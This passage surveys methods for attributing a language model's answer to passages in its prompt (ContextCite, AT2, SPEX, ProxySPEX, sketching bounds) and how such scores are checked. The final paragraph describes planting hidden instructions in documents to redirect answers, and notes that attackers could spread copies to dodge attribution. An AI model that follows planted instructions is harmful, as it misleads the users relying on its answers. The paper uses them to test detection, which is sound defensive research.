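ContextCite can also miss a passage whose effect passes through an earlier part of the answer. Suppose the model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." To explain the second sentence, the analyst keeps the first one fixed and removes passages from the prompt. The model can still work out the age from the first sentence, so the passage with the birth date gets a low score. That score measures only the passage's direct effect. Measuring the total effect would require letting the model rewrite the first sentence too.

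### Reusing computation and using smaller models

Liu and colleagues looked for faster ways to compute the leave-one-out scores. Their first technique, caching, stores values the model has already computed. In most language models, the internal values at each word depend only on that word and the words before it, so removing sentence 600 leaves the values for sentences 1 to 599 unchanged, and the analyst can reuse them. Caching halves the computation in theory, and in practice it made the scoring 1.6 times as fast.

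The second technique is to remove whole paragraphs first, keep the few with the highest scores, and remove single sentences only from those. It works if the effect of removing a paragraph is close to the sum of its sentences' scores. The correlation between the two was 0.97 on HotpotQA, a collection of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. Removing a paragraph can also reveal the effect of a fact that two of its sentences share, but not of one that appears in two different paragraphs.

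A third technique is to give the large model's answer to a smaller model and compute the scores there. For a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, scores from an 8-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.94 with the exact scores, and scores from a 1-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.88. Models from a different family did somewhat worse. A smaller model may also store fewer facts from training, which would make it depend more on the passages than the large model does. The analyst can reduce such errors by using the small model only to select promising sentences and then testing those on the large one.

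Together, these techniques made attribution more than 300 times as fast, so explaining an answer took about a thirtieth of the time needed to write it. At that speed, the 2.5 hours for 1,000 sentences would fall to 30 seconds. But the test prompts averaged only 38 to 50 sentences or paragraphs. Liu and colleagues left out research papers with 60 or more paragraphs, partly because computing the exact scores for comparison would have taken too long. The techniques' accuracy is therefore uncertain on long prompts, where the speedup is most useful.

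Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, avoid new removals altogether once they have trained their method, AT2. A language model has many attention heads, each with its own attention weights for the earlier words. Averaging these weights over all heads gives good attributions for some models and poor ones for others. AT2 instead learns how much to rely on each head:

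score of i = Σₕ θₕ × (attention that head h gives to passage i)

AT2 fits the coefficients θₕ using 2,000 training examples with 32 random removals each, which takes 64,000 forward passes. Explaining a new answer then takes less than half the time of one forward pass. AT2 needs less total computation than ContextCite with 32 passes per answer once there are more than about 2,000 answers to explain. It was about as accurate as fitting a separate regression to each answer with many removals, even when the training examples came from a different task.

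AT2 therefore removes parts of the prompt during training but not when it explains a new answer. If the new prompt arranges facts in an unusual way, the attention weights may no longer predict how removing part of it would change the answer. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, similarly fine-tune language models to predict whether removing part of an input would change an answer.

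### Finding combinations

Linear methods can't distinguish passages that repeat each other from passages that the answer needs together. The table applies them to the two museum questions, with all effects measured in log-probability:

| | A and B state the same fact | The answer needs both A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Drop after removing A | 0 | 3 |
| Drop after removing B | 0 | 3 |
| Drop after removing both | 3 | 3 |
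| Regression weight of each passage | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Interaction between A and B | −0.75 | +0.75 |

The last row comes from writing the log-probability as

c₀ + c₁s₁ + c₂s₂ + c₁₂s₁s₂

where s₁ is +1 if A is present and −1 if it isn't, and s₂ does the same for B. In both cases c₁ and c₂ are 0.75. Only the interaction c₁₂ differs, and its sign shows whether the passages repeat or complement each other.

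With n passages, this formula has 2ⁿ terms, one for each combination of passages. Earlier methods for finding interactions could handle only about 20 inputs. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) raised the limit to about 1,000 by assuming that only a few terms are large and that each of these involves only a few inputs.

SPEX chooses its removals so that the terms fall into 256 groups, and it can measure the sum of each group. If a group contains only one large term, SPEX has to identify the combination of passages that term represents. Reversing the presence of certain passages flips the term's sign only if the combination contains an odd number of them. The pattern of signs over several such changes identifies the combination. Kang and colleagues took the changes from an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages from noisy signals, so the method can tolerate some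 errors in the measurements. SPEX repeats the procedure with three different groupings.

SPEX needs roughly 3 × 256 × 5 × log₂ n forward passes for n inputs, so going from 100 inputs to 1,000 requires only one and a half times as many. On long inputs, it predicted the model's outputs up to 20% better than methods that score inputs separately. But *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that SPEX still needs about 20,000 passes for 100 inputs.

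ProxySPEX uses about a tenth as many passes. Butler and colleagues noticed that when a combination of three inputs matters, the pairs within it usually matter too. In two tasks, when they dropped one input from each of the largest interactions, more than 80% of the resulting combinations were also among the largest. Ensembles of decision trees are good at learning such patterns, so ProxySPEX trains an ensemble to predict the language model's output when random inputs are removed. It then extracts the interactions from the trees, and about 200 terms were enough to reproduce the trees' predictions.

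If ProxySPEX kept the same advantage at 1,000 sentences, it would need about 3,000 passes, or 7.5 hours on the 70-billion-parameter model. That is three times as long as leave-one-out attribution, but it could reveal that A and B repeat each other. Many copies would still be a problem, because five copies of a fact spread the drop of 3 over 32 terms of about 0.09 each, which breaks the assumption that a few large terms explain the output.

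The same problem arises inside the network, where researchers replace the activity of one component, such as a neuron or an attention head, with its activity on another input. Testing components one at a time takes one forward pass each, and testing every combination of n components takes 2ⁿ passes. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that learns a ranking of the components instead. At each training step, the method picks a random number k, leaves mostly the k highest-ranked components unchanged, partly or fully replaces the rest, and adjusts the ranking to preserve the original output. On a public benchmark for finding the components behind a behaviour, it scored 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the next best entry. Arora and colleagues warn that this score mostly rewards large sets of components and has no upper limit. If two components are interchangeable,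 a small set needs only one of them, so the ranking may put the other far down.

### A guarantee that does not depend on length

None of these faster methods guarantees how close its scores are to the exact leave-one-out values. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, give such a guarantee for models that meet a condition called stability. Their method estimates all the leave-one-out values to within an error proportional to ε, using a number of model calls of order

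√log(1/ε) / ε

The number of calls doesn't depend on the length of the prompt, although each call takes longer for a longer prompt. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 takes about 14 times as many calls.

The method allows an analyst to remove a passage partially. A weight wᵢ of 0 keeps passage i, a weight of 1 removes it, and a weight in between reduces the attention that the model can give it. The output near the full prompt is then a Taylor series:

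φ(w) = φ(0) + Σᵢ aᵢwᵢ + Σᵢⱼ bᵢⱼwᵢwⱼ + …

Removing only passage i sets wᵢ to 1 and leaves the other weights at 0, so the output becomes φ(0) + aᵢ + bᵢᵢ plus higher-order terms. One forward and one backward pass give φ(0) and all the aᵢ. The difficulty is finding the bᵢᵢ without computing all n² entries bᵢⱼ.

Stability means the coefficients shrink quickly at higher orders. For each order r, the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients must be at most α(B)/Bʳ for every positive B, where α doesn't grow with the length of the prompt. At B = 4, the limits are α(4)/4 for the first order, α(4)/16 for the second and α(4)/64 for the third. The condition also limits how many passages can matter. If α(4) is 1, for example, at most six of the aᵢ can be larger than 0.1.

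Liaw and colleagues estimate the bᵢᵢ by sketching, which means measuring a large table through a few random combinations of its entries. Suppose the analyst gives each of two passages a random sign, +1 or −1. Differentiating the gradient in the direction of these signs gives the table multiplied by them, without computing the table. Multiplying the first entry of the result by the first passage's sign gives b₁₁ + b₁₂ if the signs are equal and b₁₁ − b₁₂ if they differ. The average over many random signs is b₁₁. The published method uses random complex numbers instead of signs so that the procedure also works for higher orders.

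The estimates are noisy, but stability limits their total error over all passages, so only a limited number of passages can have large errors. The method estimates which ones these are and removes each separately to get its exact value. The 2019 method also needed second derivatives, but it took them at the mean input, which is far from any real example, while this method starts the series from the actual prompt.

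Liaw and colleagues also prove that no method can reduce the number of calls by more than a constant factor and still guarantee the same accuracy, if each call returns only the output, its gradient and further derivatives of the gradient in a chosen direction. This limit doesn't apply to methods that use other information from inside the network, such as AT2, which uses attention weights. The bound is also set by the hardest stable functions, so a real prompt in which only two sentences matter may be much easier.

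The constant factor is large. With the settings used in the proof, an ε of 0.01 and 99% confidence require about 110,000 calls, so for a prompt with fewer pieces than that, removing each piece separately would take fewer calls. The error bound is ε times α(4). A passage can have a leave-one-out score of 3 only if α(4) is at least 9, which would make the bound at least 0.09. Such constants are often larger than necessary, and the method may work with far fewer calls in practice.

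The only experiment was very small. Liaw and colleagues gave a Llama model with 1 billion parameters 12 short passages, one of which stated that a ceramic coating turns blue when heated, and asked it about the colour. They got that passage's exact score by removing it separately, and estimated the scores of the other 11 using eight sketches. The estimated coefficients shrank over the first four orders, as stability requires, and the new sketches were less noisy than an earlier kind.

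The paper calls its experiment "extremely minimal" and acknowledges that removing each of the 12 passages in turn might have been faster. The measured coefficients also left out the passage with the answer, which had by far the largest effect. The guarantee depends on α staying the same as prompts get longer, which a single prompt with 12 passages can't show. Measuring the coefficients on prompts with 100 and 1,000 passages would be a useful next step. Even a perfect estimate would assign zero to each of two copies of the same fact, because that is their true leave-one-out value.

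### Checking the scores

An analyst can check a method on random removals of passages that the method didn't use. She adds up the method's scores for the remaining passages to predict how likely the answer will be, runs the model, and compares the rankings of the predicted and actual probabilities. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend setting aside a few removals for this check, because a poor match can be a sign that a linear model doesn't fit. Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on 10,000 random removals per example and measured how much of the variation in the output it explained.

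The test checks the estimate but not the choice of intervention, because the predictions and the measurements use the same kind of removal. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the second sentence makes "he" refer to John. If the model is asked who visits San Francisco, the deletion removes a fact about Charlie and creates a false claim about John. A method that perfectly predicts the model's new answer would pass the test, even though the score it gives the deleted sentence combines both effects.

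Researchers also remove text in different ways. ContextCite deletes it, SPEX replaces it with a mask symbol, and AT2 blocks the model's attention to it. These methods can give different scores for the same sentence, just as different ways of filling in a removed part of a photograph can. Blocking attention keeps the other words in their original positions, while deletion moves them closer together. Testing with new removals of the same kind can't show which method best answers the user's question.

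The number of sentences removed matters too. If each of 1,000 sentences has an even chance of removal, nearly every random prompt loses between 450 and 550 of them. A method can predict the model's outputs on these prompts well and still be wrong about the effect of removing one sentence from the full prompt. In the museum example, the regression weight of 1.5 is right on average over random removals, but removing passage A alone has no effect. A user who wants to know whether the answer would have changed without one document needs the effect of removing it alone rather than the average.

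The scores can also be checked against evidence that people have marked. HotpotQA includes the sentences that annotators considered necessary for each answer. Liu and colleagues found that their techniques could make attribution 300 times as fast with a 10% loss of agreement with these annotations. Kang and colleagues report that the interactions SPEX found also matched the annotations.

Agreement with the annotations is reassuring, but annotators mark the sentences a reader needs, which may differ from those the model used. If the model answers from memory, a correct attribution will disagree with the annotations. A method will also seem wrong if it credits an unmarked copy of the same fact. The comparison is most useful when the model answers correctly with the marked sentences and fails without them, because the analyst then knows that those sentences matter.

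Researchers can get closer to a known answer by planting a cause. Cohen-Wang and colleagues inserted hidden instructions into documents to change the model's answers, which is also how some attackers manipulate these systems. ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time. This is strong evidence that it can find a single passage with a large effect. But an attacker could put the same instruction in several documents, and each copy would get a lower score. Repeating the experiment with two or five copies would test whether a method can find causes that can substitute for one another.
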